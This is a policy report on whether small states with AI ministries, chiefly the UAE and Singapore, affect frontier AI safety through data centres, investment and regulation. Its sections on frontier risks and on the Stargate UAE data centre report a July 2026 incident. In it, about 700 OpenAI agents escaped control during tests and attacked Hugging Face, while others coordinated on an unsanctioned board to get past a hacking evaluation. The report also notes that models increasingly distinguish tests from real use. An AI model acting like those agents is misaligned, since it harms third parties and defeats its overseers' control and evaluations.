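# What small states with AI ministries contribute to frontier AI safety

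## The states concerned and what frontier AI safety requires

The most capable AI models come from companies in the United States and China, but a few much smaller states also have a role in the industry. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) hosts data centres for American developers, Qatar's state investment fund has bought shares in some of those developers, Singapore tests models and organises safety research, and Kazakhstan has followed the UAE in making a minister responsible for AI. It is much less clear whether any of this makes the most capable models safer. That depends on what those models are, what could go wrong with them, and who can do something about it.

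### Frontier AI and its severe risks

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, writing software or operating a computer. Frontier AI means the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Models keep becoming more capable, so one that was at the frontier in 2024 is far behind it now.

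Legislators want a firmer line than that, so some count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) adopts that figure to decide which countries host a frontier developer. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, defines the frontier by capability alone, with no numerical threshold. Its definition also covers robots and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention) built on the models. The choice of definition does not affect the argument here, but the capability definition will probably age better, because developers now get part of their gains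 from extra computing power when a model is used, which a count of training operations leaves out.

Frontier AI safety means preventing severe harm from frontier models. It excludes much else that people call AI safety, such as work on biased hiring software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes three dangers that frontier AI safety covers. The first is that models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them; in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The second is that models can help with biological and chemical weapons. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such weapons. The third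 is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, but the World Internet Conference group concedes that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but their evidence predates December 2025.

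In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped the company's control during tests of AI agents and attacked another AI company, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives figures from an independent review by the research institute METR. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. Some 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation. The attack ended, so this was not a full loss of control, but it makes the earlier judgement about current systems look dated.

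### Where anyone can act on these risks

A model depends on many parties before it reaches a user, and each of them can make it somewhat safer or more dangerous. There are seven points at which this can happen:

- Chips. Both training a model and running it for users (inference) take large numbers of specialised processors. American companies design the best of them, and the US government decides which foreign buyers need a licence.
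- Data centres, which house the chips and supply power and cooling. An owner or host government can control who enters the building and, in the last resort, cut the electricity.
- Money. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars by Bengio and colleagues' estimate, and developers have announced data-centre investments in the hundreds of billions. Whoever pays can try to attach conditions.
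- Model design: the training data, the training methods and the safeguards. The developer chooses all three. Schwab and colleagues stress that a model's capabilities are fixed at this stage, and that every product built on the model inherits them.
- Testing for dangerous abilities, by the developer, by private evaluators or by an AI safety institute (a public body that studies advanced models, usually without the power to block a release). Testers have a harder job than they did, because models more often distinguish a test from real use.
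- Release. The developer decides when a model goes out, to whom and in what form. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can never recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.
- Use. Companies, public agencies and individuals decide what to do with a finished model. Any government can regulate them on its own territory, watch for misuse and require reports of accidents.

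A model's design and release probably matter most for how dangerous it is, and the developer controls almost all of both, subject to its home government's requirements. Some of the smaller states can, however, offer data centres and money, and all of them have authority over how models are used within their borders. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI built the agents, chose the test and set up the restrictions that failed. A foreign government with the servers on its territory could perhaps have shut them down if it had known what was running on them.

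To affect design or release, then, a state has to make access to what it holds, such as electricity or investment, conditional on what the developer does. This is leverage, the ability to change another party's decision by granting or withholding something that party cannot easily replace. A country offering land and cheap power therefore has little leverage over a developer that can get the same terms in another country.

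### Small states and AI middle powers

In this report, a small state is one with a small population or economy and no frontier developer. Which states qualify is open to argument, because a state's population is often a poor guide to the size of its economy. Singapore and the UAE each have a larger economy than Thailand, although Thailand has more than ten times as many people as Singapore.

Some writers define small states by dependence instead of size. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, describes small states as relying on larger powers for security, markets and technology, which exposes them to coercion. One of its examples is the 2017 blockade of Qatar by states including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. With AI, the fear is of losing access to models, and the commentary quotes a developer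 in the region who asks, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" By this standard Switzerland is small too, even though its economy is worth more than a trillion dollars.

"Middle power" has no settled definition either. Scholars of international relations have based the label on military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies or a country's own description of itself. Writers on AI have tended to use it more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft duties for AI providers are among the most demanding they found. Like them, this report looks at a country's position in the AI economy. It defines an AI middle power as a state of any size, outside the United States and China, that hosts no frontier developer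 but has some influence on how models are used, bought or regulated.

Some countries fit even this version awkwardly. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, and the two countries count as middle powers only because Schwab and colleagues estimate that neither company has crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. Britain also counts as a middle power, presumably because Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London, has an American parent company.

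The two labels also overlap. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) puts Singapore among the middle powers, while RSIS treats it as a small state. Both are reasonable, since Singapore has only about six million people but ranks third, behind the US and China, on the index of national AI capacity that Chatham House uses. Chatham House also lists the UAE (20th on the index) and Saudi Arabia (14th) as middle powers, but not Qatar or Kazakhstan.

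One problem with calling a state a "middle power" is that doing so assumes it has some influence. The government in Abu Dhabi probably influences how its ministries use chatbots, but it may have no influence over how a company in San Francisco trains its next model.

### The five states

This report focuses on the UAE and Singapore and compares them with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kazakhstan, each of which has a different mix of money, computing capacity and government machinery. An AI ministry here means a ministry or ministerial post with "artificial intelligence" in its formal title. The gross domestic product figures are International Monetary Fund forecasts for 2026. Qatar's population figure comes from the World Bank and Singapore's from Global Finance's *Singapore GDP & Economic Overview*; the other populations are round numbers.

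| State | Population | Economy (GDP) | Main AI asset | AI ministry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About 11 million | $661 billion | Stargate UAE, a data-centre cluster in Abu Dhabi | Yes, a ministerial post since 2017 |
| Singapore | 6.1 million | $668 billion | Safety testing and research; more than 70 data centres | No |
| Saudi Arabia | About 35 million | $1,343 billion | HUMAIN, a state-owned AI company | No; it has a Data and AI Authority |
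| Qatar | 3.2 million | $203 billion | Its sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority | No |
| Kazakhstan | About 20 million | $398 billion | A national supercomputer | Yes, a full ministry since 2025 |

Singapore has no ministry with AI in its title, but this report includes it because its safety work may well be the most substantial of the five states' and is the best evidence that a small state can contribute at all. It runs AI Verify, a programme for testing AI systems, and it brought researchers together behind the Singapore Consensus, a set of priorities for AI safety research. The UAE and Kazakhstan do have AI ministries, though it is hard to tell from a minister's title what powers the minister has.

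It is a stretch to call Saudi Arabia small, since its economy is twice the size of the UAE's and its population three times as large. But like the UAE, it has oil wealth, ambitions in data centres and no frontier developer. The two have handled the rivalry between the US and China differently. Chatham House describes the UAE as having picked the American side, and in return it got OpenAI's first Stargate site abroad, a cluster of one gigawatt (roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN stresses independence from both superpowers and invests in Arabic-language models, while the Chinese company Huawei supports cloud services for the Saudi government.

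Qatar has the fewest people and the smallest economy of the five, but it has a large investment fund. The fund's money comes from oil and gas, and the World Bank reports that conflict in the Middle East has directly disrupted Qatar's production. Kazakhstan has neither a fund as significant in AI nor an American data-centre project on the scale of Abu Dhabi's, so it is useful mainly for showing what a ministry can do without them.

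None of these states builds frontier models, although the Gulf states could afford to train one. The UAE alone has committed $200 billion to AI infrastructure, several hundred times Bengio and colleagues' figure for the cost of developing a leading system. But a developer also needs specialised staff, vast amounts of data and a great many chips, and obtaining the best chips requires US government approval. These states may also lack the motive. According to Chatham House, only the United States and China are trying to dominate the frontier, while other countries concentrate on areas with a clear social or industrial benefit. Singapore's SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, is one such project.

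### What counts as a contribution

A better test of whether a government's work contributes to frontier AI safety is what happened to a frontier model as a result. Governments call nearly everything they do in AI responsible or safe, so their own descriptions help little.

A strong contribution lowers the risk of severe harm by changing what a frontier developer builds, tests or releases. An example would be Abu Dhabi refusing to switch on a new cluster until outside experts had tested the model meant for it, and the developer delaying the launch to allow the tests.

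A weaker contribution supplies knowledge, people or institutions that others use. For example, a laboratory in Singapore might publish a way to detect when a model has recognised a test, and evaluators in London might adopt it. In a real case, the UAE, Singapore and Saudi Arabia all nominated experts to the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues and gave technical feedback on their text. Such contributions are weaker in the sense that their effect is less direct, but useful research might eventually do more good than a condition in a single contract.

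A contribution is negative if it speeds up development or weakens safeguards. For example, a sovereign fund's investment would be a negative contribution if it let a developer start its next training run a year early with no extra safety work.

One deal can fall under more than one of these headings. A host government might gain inspection rights and, in the same contract, give the developer computing power that lets it move faster. The two effects then have to be weighed separately, and there may be no good way to work out their net effect.

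Counting speed as a harm is debatable. Safeguards and public institutions take time to build, and Bengio and colleagues note that a fast pace pushes developers to put speed ahead of managing risk. A Gulf official could fairly reply that the developer would have found power and money elsewhere, so the deal sped up very little. But if the developer could so easily have gone elsewhere, the state had little leverage over it and would have struggled to make it do anything more safely. Claims of a strong contribution face the same problem, because a developer may agree to a test it was going to run anyway. A signed agreement is therefore weak evidence by itself. Better evidence would be a change of plan that the developer attributes to the state's demand, or a test or safeguard that appears only where the state asked for it.

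## What AI ministries do and what they control

A state can attach a safety condition to a data centre or an investment only if someone who wants the condition has a say in the deal. In the UAE, the minister for artificial intelligence seems to have little say in such deals. The minister's main job is to get AI into government offices, while a small group in Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate, controls the money and negotiates for the chips. Singapore divides these tasks differently, and has done its safety work through a ministry without AI in its name.

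### The UAE's minister for artificial intelligence

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, created the post of AI minister in October 2017 and gave it to Omar Al Olama, a 27-year-old official from the prime minister's office. No country had appointed one before. GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the aim was to make the UAE the "world's most prepared country" for AI.

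Al Olama is a minister of state, a rank below full minister, and his early powers were modest. The Cabinet put him in charge of a ten-member council with representatives from every emirate. According to The National's *UAE Cabinet forms Artificial Intelligence Council*, the council's task was to work out where government departments and schools could use AI. In 2020 the prime minister added the digital economy and remote work to his responsibilities.

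The minister's main policy document is the *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. Governance and regulation is the last of its eight objectives and takes up two of about 45 pages. Those pages cover a review of national governance, an international roundtable and an intergovernmental panel on AI. The economic goal is much more specific, at 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) of additional growth.

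Al Olama has nevertheless talked about severe risks for years. In October 2023 he warned of a "big catastrophe" if regulation took too long and said that future systems could threaten people by behaving unexpectedly, according to The National's *Big catastrophe looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* (2023). Seven weeks later he warned about too much regulation, drawing a comparison with the scribes who kept the printing press out of the Middle East for nearly 200 years, according to Hetzner's *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (2023). Both warnings are consistent with wanting light rules soon, but they give little idea of what those rules should be.

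He has been clearer about what governments should regulate. In a talk reported in Dubai Future Foundation's *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned to lead the development of AI applications*, he said "You cannot govern AI," but added that governments can govern "use cases." This is a natural position for a country that uses frontier models but does not build them. But regulating use cases would do little about the dangers that arise before a model has users. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and rules about how hospitals or banks use AI would not have applied to them.

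IT-Online reported Al Olama as saying that anyone, anywhere, could create artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work), so no single country could deal with it alone. In July 2026 he told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that the world could avoid tyrannical AI. Combs's *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* (2026) reports that the priority he set there was access to technology and infrastructure.

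*'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* (Christou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the UAE's AI minister called on the major powers to agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems. Autonomous weapons are dangerous but largely a separate problem from frontier AI safety, since a drone can pick out targets with a small specialised model. The appeal also leaves the major powers to negotiate the rules.

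Al Olama's most concrete contribution may be his membership of the UN's advisory body on AI from 2023. The following year the body recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, and the UN has since set up both. He was one of 39 members, so he deserves only a small share of the credit, and it is hard to connect the panel or the dialogue to a change in any frontier model.

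### The AI and Data Authority

On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced a federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, chaired by Al Olama, that reports directly to the Cabinet. The authority absorbs Al Olama's office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator, and the UAE Data Office, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. The Data Office added little because it had never become fully operational, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

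The merger gives Al Olama much more to run. The authority will manage the federal government's data, design its digital services, propose legislation, set AI standards and make sure that federal bodies comply with them. *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, an analysis by another law firm, Al Tamimi & Company, notes that the UAE has no standalone federal AI law and that it is unclear whether the authority will get powers to make rules, supervise private companies or enforce anything.

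The AI authority's founding law should settle this. For example, the President issued the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law of 2025* (2025), with the Cabinet's approval, to create a National Media Authority. The June announcement of the AI authority mentions no such decree and gives no budget or staff numbers. The UAE's personal data law is also a discouraging precedent. It came into force in January 2022, but in June 2026 companies were still waiting for the regulations needed to make it work.

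The authority could still affect developers as a customer. The Cabinet wants half of the government's sectors, services and operations to run on AI agents within two years, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*. A buyer that large could refuse any model that outside experts had not tested. But the Cabinet has also given every federal body 90 days to choose, design and begin introducing an agent, and it holds ministers directly accountable for delivery. The short deadline discourages federal bodies from rejecting a model.

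Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, one of the President's brothers, outranks Al Olama on AI even at the federal level. He chairs the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which reviews policy and legislation from across the federal government. The council is an existing body that the prime minister renamed in April 2026.

### Abu Dhabi's council and Sheikh Tahnoon

Each emirate has its own ruler, budget and companies. Abu Dhabi holds most of the country's oil, and its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is also President of the UAE. In January 2024 he created the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* describes the council's remit as policy on research, infrastructure and investment. A frontier developer would come to Abu Dhabi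 for infrastructure and investment.

The council's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, another of the President's brothers. He has been the UAE's national security adviser since 2016 and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi since 2023. According to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*, he also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign fund with more than $1 trillion by some estimates, as well as G42, the country's leading AI and cloud company, and MGX, a technology investment company.

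The council and the companies have other ties besides a shared chairman. Seven weeks after its creation, the council announced the launch of MGX, with G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala as founding partners, according to UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The President changed the council's membership in February 2025. The nine people named in Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues a resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* include Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, but not Al Olama.

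Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* lists four of the nine, including Sheikh Tahnoon, as members of G42's board. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which owns a minority stake in G42, is also on G42's board. Abu Dhabi's government credits the council with "regulating" AI policy as well as developing it, so G42's chief executive has a seat on the body that oversees the company's industry.

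This arrangement could in principle help safety. Sheikh Tahnoon could discuss chips, power and investment and demand outside testing in the same conversation, and a developer would have reason to believe he could follow through. Few officials have that much to bargain with. But delaying a model would hurt companies he chairs, and nobody else in the system seems to have both the motive and the authority to insist on a delay.

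### Who makes the decisions

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information took its present name in 2024. It oversees the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both promotes and regulates the digital industry, and GovTech, which builds the government's digital services. It also manages the Cyber Security Agency, which formally belongs to the Prime Minister's Office.

Outlook India, retelling a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how the UAE got a deal for American chips. American officials worried that G42's links with Chinese companies would let advanced technology reach Beijing. A CIA officer working under diplomatic cover in Abu Dhabi examined the company, then advised Sheikh Tahnoon on what to change. G42 removed Chinese technology from its systems. A senior US Commerce Department official came to inspect and left satisfied, and in April 2024 Microsoft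 announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42.

Shortly before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Sheikh Tahnoon met Trump in March, and two months later the US administration pledged about 500,000 advanced chips a year to the UAE, roughly a fifth of them for G42. In return, the UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Critics have asked whether the cryptocurrency and chip deals were connected, and the White House denies any conflict of interest.

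This account does not mention Al Olama. It shows that a foreign government can get G42 to change its systems when G42's access to chips depends on it, but the condition concerned Chinese equipment and was unrelated to model safety.

Singapore has made no comparable deal between governments. Private data-centre operators buy most of the chips there, subject to American export rules. Land and power are scarce, which gives the state control over who builds data centres. IMDA and the Economic Development Board, which recruits foreign investors, jointly choose which operators may build large new ones. They selected four in 2023, mainly on energy efficiency and benefits to the economy. IMDA also publishes AI safety guidance, but it has not used its role in choosing operators to ask for safer models.

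The UAE's AI minister again seems to have no formal part in decisions to invest in a laboratory. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, and Sheikh Tahnoon chaired the MGX board meeting that reviewed the investment in May 2026, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). In Singapore, the state investors GIC and Temasek choose their own investments. Ministers sit on GIC's board, but the government's stated policy is to stay out of individual investments. Singapore's digital ministry is therefore as far removed from these decisions as the UAE's AI minister is, but in Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon both chairs MGX and makes AI policy.

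Al Olama has a larger but shared role in making rules. A federal law in the UAE starts with the Cabinet and needs the President's approval. For example, the Cabinet has ordered a draft law on AI in healthcare that will cover licensing, safety standards and legal liability (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*). Federal rules also do not apply to everyone. The financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have their own data protection regulators, which Morgan Lewis considers more active than any at the federal level.

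In Singapore, IMDA can publish voluntary guidance on its own authority, and has done so for chatbots and for agents. Binding rules need a law, so to ban deepfakes of election candidates, the digital ministry took a bill to Parliament, which passed it in October 2024.

Signing a declaration gives an AI minister the most to do. The UAE's international position on AI, which the Cabinet approved in October 2024, came from the offices of Al Olama and Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE's stance on AI Policy* (2024), it commits the country to argue for "built-in checkpoints" in AI tools that would let governments enforce standards. This demand concerns how developers design their models, and it goes further than Al Olama's preference for governing how AI is used.

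Different people speak for the UAE at international meetings on AI. Sharaf addressed a meeting in Geneva on AI and defence in March 2025, as The National's *World must ensure AI weapons do not fall into wrong hands* (2025) reports. Later that year the foreign trade minister attended the launch of the UN's dialogue on AI governance, according to Aletihad's *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance during landmark AI Global Dialogue* (2025). Al Olama took part in the same dialogue in July 2026, on behalf of the President. Singapore has been more consistent. Josephine Teo represented it at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 as communications minister, and she kept the job when the ministry changed its name.

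### Kazakhstan, Canada and Britain

Kazakhstan's President created the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development by decree in September 2025. Its minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, is also a deputy prime minister, so he outranks Al Olama, and he runs a full ministry. The ministry's published list of duties is broad, and includes the space industry, electronics, map-making, telecommunications, personal data, digital assets and information security. The list doesn't mention AI, probably because most of the duties come from the digital ministry that the new ministry replaced.

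Kazakhstan has since passed an AI law, but its ministry appears to deal with frontier developers as a customer. The ministry's recent news includes the arrival of Google's Gemini in Kazakh and a training course for executives with experts from OpenAI's education programme. Neither gives the ministry any influence over how Google or OpenAI builds a model.

Richer countries have begun to create similar posts. Canada appointed Evan Solomon minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation in May 2025, supported by the existing industry department. Capacity's *The changing role of AI leaders as global priorities evolve* (2026) reports that Britain gave its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a place in the cabinet in July 2026, while merging the science and technology department into the business department. His responsibilities include the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.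 Neither Al Olama nor Madiyev has such an institute. Albania's "minister" Diella, which the prime minister presented in 2025 as responsible for public procurement, is software and not a comparable post.

### Whether a ministry leads to more safety work

Supporters of a dedicated ministry can argue that an AI minister has a reason to follow the subject every week and raise it in cabinet, while a telecoms or industry minister has plenty of other work. Continuity may be a greater benefit than this extra attention. Al Olama has held his post for nine years, through the whole period in which chatbots and agents appeared, whereas Chris Fall resigned as head of the US government's AI testing centre in July 2026 after three months.

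A third argument for an AI ministry is that it gives foreign governments and companies one point of contact, but this argument is weaker in practice. Three different officials have represented the UAE at international meetings on AI since March 2025, and anyone who wants to discuss chips or investment has to deal with Sheikh Tahnoon.

The main objection is that the same people promote AI and oversee it. The UAE's new authority has to raise the digital economy's share of GDP and also set standards for AI. The National's *AI could help ease climate risks but human ingenuity needed* (2024) reports that Al Olama publicly celebrated Microsoft's investment in G42. In 2021 he also became chairman of Dubai's chamber of commerce for digital businesses, which would make it awkward for him to tell those businesses that a model they want is not ready.

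This is a conflict of interest, but Singapore has it too, since IMDA promotes the industry it regulates. Singapore still seems to do more safety work than the UAE or Kazakhstan, the two small states here with AI ministries, so combining the roles evidently does not prevent such work. It probably matters more that somebody has a budget and staff for testing, which Singapore has provided through a safety institute at one of its universities.

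The order of events also counts against the idea that ministries produce safety work. Canada opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, six months before Solomon's appointment. Britain had a junior minister for AI when it founded its own institute in 2023, but the push came from the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Ten governments, including those of Singapore and Kenya, launched an international network of these institutes in 2024. The UAE was not among them, although it had appointed the world's first AI minister seven years earlier.

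It is still unclear whether having an AI ministry makes a state more likely to do safety work. Singapore shows that a state can do this work without one, and the UAE shows that having one for years does not guarantee a testing institute. The few examples are mostly less than two years old, and the countries differ in wealth, political system and scientific staff. Governments that already care about AI are also more likely to create a ministry, which would make ministries look more effective than they are. Britain may eventually provide a better test, because its institute existed for almost three years before the AI minister joined the cabinet. If the institute's budget or access to unreleased models now grows faster than before, the new post could be part of the reason.

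## Hosting AI data centres

The UAE's main bargaining asset with a frontier developer is Stargate UAE, a cluster of data centres that Sheikh Tahnoon's company G42 is building near Abu Dhabi for OpenAI to use. Its planned capacity is 1 gigawatt. The cluster would be the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus, which the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025 along with an agreement between their governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A site of that size gives Abu Dhabi some influence over OpenAI's work, but how much depends on which models run there and how easily OpenAI could run them elsewhere.

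### Who could stop the project

Abu Dhabi's government controls the land and electricity a data centre needs. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside the city, and the original plan covered 26 square kilometres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed people. The power is to come from nuclear, solar and gas, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025).

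Some of the gas power may come from a 1-gigawatt plant that the state-controlled utility TAQA is building for data centres. Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing for the 1 GW Al Dhafra* reports that TAQA will sell the output for 24 years to EWEC, the state company that is Abu Dhabi's only electricity supplier. *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a legal guide, notes that a data-centre owner in the emirate can also generate its own power if it has a licence. Either way, the emirate could deny a data centre power or cut it off later.

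Power is a small part of the cost, however. The gas plant costs about 3.6 billion dirhams ($980 million), while the full Stargate cluster will cost about $37.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centres. Any rich government with gas could pay for a power station. Abu Dhabi's advantage is probably speed, because the same small circle of officials can approve the land, the power plant and the data centre.

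The chips come from the American company Nvidia and need a US export licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Kamel's (2025) *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. The licence requirement lets Washington stop the project more easily than anyone else can, because G42 could replace a building contractor but has no other source of comparable chips.

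Khazna, a G42 subsidiary, is constructing the buildings and had more than 5,000 workers on site in late 2025. G42 could halt the work at any point. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, and Cisco will supply the security systems, according to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips. Either OpenAI or Oracle could pull out, and the US government could presumably order them to.

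OpenAI decides which models to install. Unless its contract gives Abu Dhabi a say in that choice, the emirate's only way to block a model is to turn off the whole site.

### Whether the first phase is running

The first 200 megawatts are probably not running yet, or have only just started. OpenAI expected them to go live in 2026, according to its *Introducing Stargate UAE*. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the sovereign fund Mubadala, told a conference that they would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. By June the target had moved to the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the opening as expected.

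On 23 November Epoch AI listed the site's capacity as zero and projected that two buildings would be working in December. This projection is tentative. The latest satellite picture was a year old, so Epoch AI estimated the date partly from the progress of a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year late.

OpenAI already runs models in the UAE. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi's government announced that its food safety authority was using OpenAI's technology, run on chips inside the country, to check food imports against regulations. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a state news agency report, does not state that the chips are at Stargate UAE, and they could easily be in one of the country's older data centres.

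The evidence suggests that Stargate UAE will mostly do inference, at least at first. OpenAI has stressed that the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. Distance from users matters for inference but hardly at all for training. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has talked about connecting every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the UAE to export AI services, which also requires inference.

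No public information rules out training, though, and the line between training and inference is less clear than it was. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the successful attempts. Generating those attempts is technically inference, and a developer can do it far from the main training site. Abu Dhabi's chips could therefore help train a new model even if OpenAI never did a conventional training run there.

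### How much computing 200 megawatts provides

Nvidia's GB300 chips come in racks of 72, and each rack draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts can power about 1,400 racks, or roughly 100,000 chips. Epoch AI puts the same capacity at 253,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit based on an older Nvidia chip, so each GB300 counts as about two and a half H100s.

The 35,000 chips that the United States authorised in November 2025 would fill about 490 racks and use 68 megawatts, a third of the first phase's capacity. Epoch AI reads later reports as allowing G42, Oracle or both to acquire 100,000 top chips a year. Each year's chips would use about 200 megawatts, so reaching the full gigawatt would take five years. Epoch AI's median estimate for reaching it is January 2028. Newer chips draw more power each, so G42 would need fewer of them, but meeting that date probably also depends on more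 generous licences.

These figures are all for IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. A whole site needs more because of cooling and other overheads. Across 99 AI data centres, Epoch AI found that total site power was 20–50% higher than IT power. The gap tends to be larger in hot places. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates that a Texas site with 1.4 gigawatts of IT power needs about 2 gigawatts in total. Stargate UAE's first phase would therefore need about 240–300 megawatts, and the full cluster 1.2–1.5 gigawatts, which is more than TAQA's new plant can generate.

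The largest AI data centre now operating, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. Stargate UAE's first phase would be about a fifth of that size, and the full cluster would be slightly larger than Colossus 2 is today. But OpenAI is also building much bigger sites in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents at that site in late 2028, compared with 2 million for the completed cluster in Abu Dhabi.

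The rest of the campus may not follow. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. This is about right for 5 gigawatts running continuously, which would use 44 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, compared with the country's current 173 TWh. But in a forecast that Hundt and colleagues cite, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects all the UAE's data centres together to use only a little over 6 TWh in 2030, up from 3 TWh in 2025. The extra 3 TWh would cover Stargate's first phase and perhaps one more project of that size. A full gigawatt of IT power would use about 8 TWh a year, even allowing for idle time, so Wood Mackenzie seems to assume that most of the cluster will not be running by 2030.

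### What a host could do for safety

A government with a data centre on its territory could impose four kinds of safety requirement:

- Reports of large training runs. The host could make the operator declare any run above a threshold, such as California's 10²⁶ operations. Even the first phase could cross that line. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, a plausible efficiency, it would take between six and twelve days, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.
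- Inspections. Inspectors could count the chips and check who enters the building. To find out which model was running, they would need the operator's records and a good deal of its help.
- Incident reports, for example when a model gets round its restrictions or someone copies its weights. The host would learn only about incidents that the operator noticed.
- Cutting the power, either in an emergency or as a penalty for breaking the other rules.

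A host could use an electricity meter to check some of what the operator told it. Conventional training keeps thousands of chips busy in step for days or weeks, while inference rises and falls with users' working hours, so power use roughly indicates which is happening. An operator could blur the pattern by mixing the two. The host would most want to know whether a model was dangerous, but the meter could not show this, because a model that helps design a weapon can draw the same power as one that writes advertisements.

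Each of these measures has precedents, but few of them concern frontier safety. The closest is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and owners to report large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The American official who inspected G42 before Microsoft's investment was looking for Chinese technology. In 2024 Singapore's Parliament amended the Cybersecurity Act to cover major data-centre and cloud companies and make them report serious cyber incidents. They would have to report a hacking attack on a data centre, but not necessarily the escape of an AI model.

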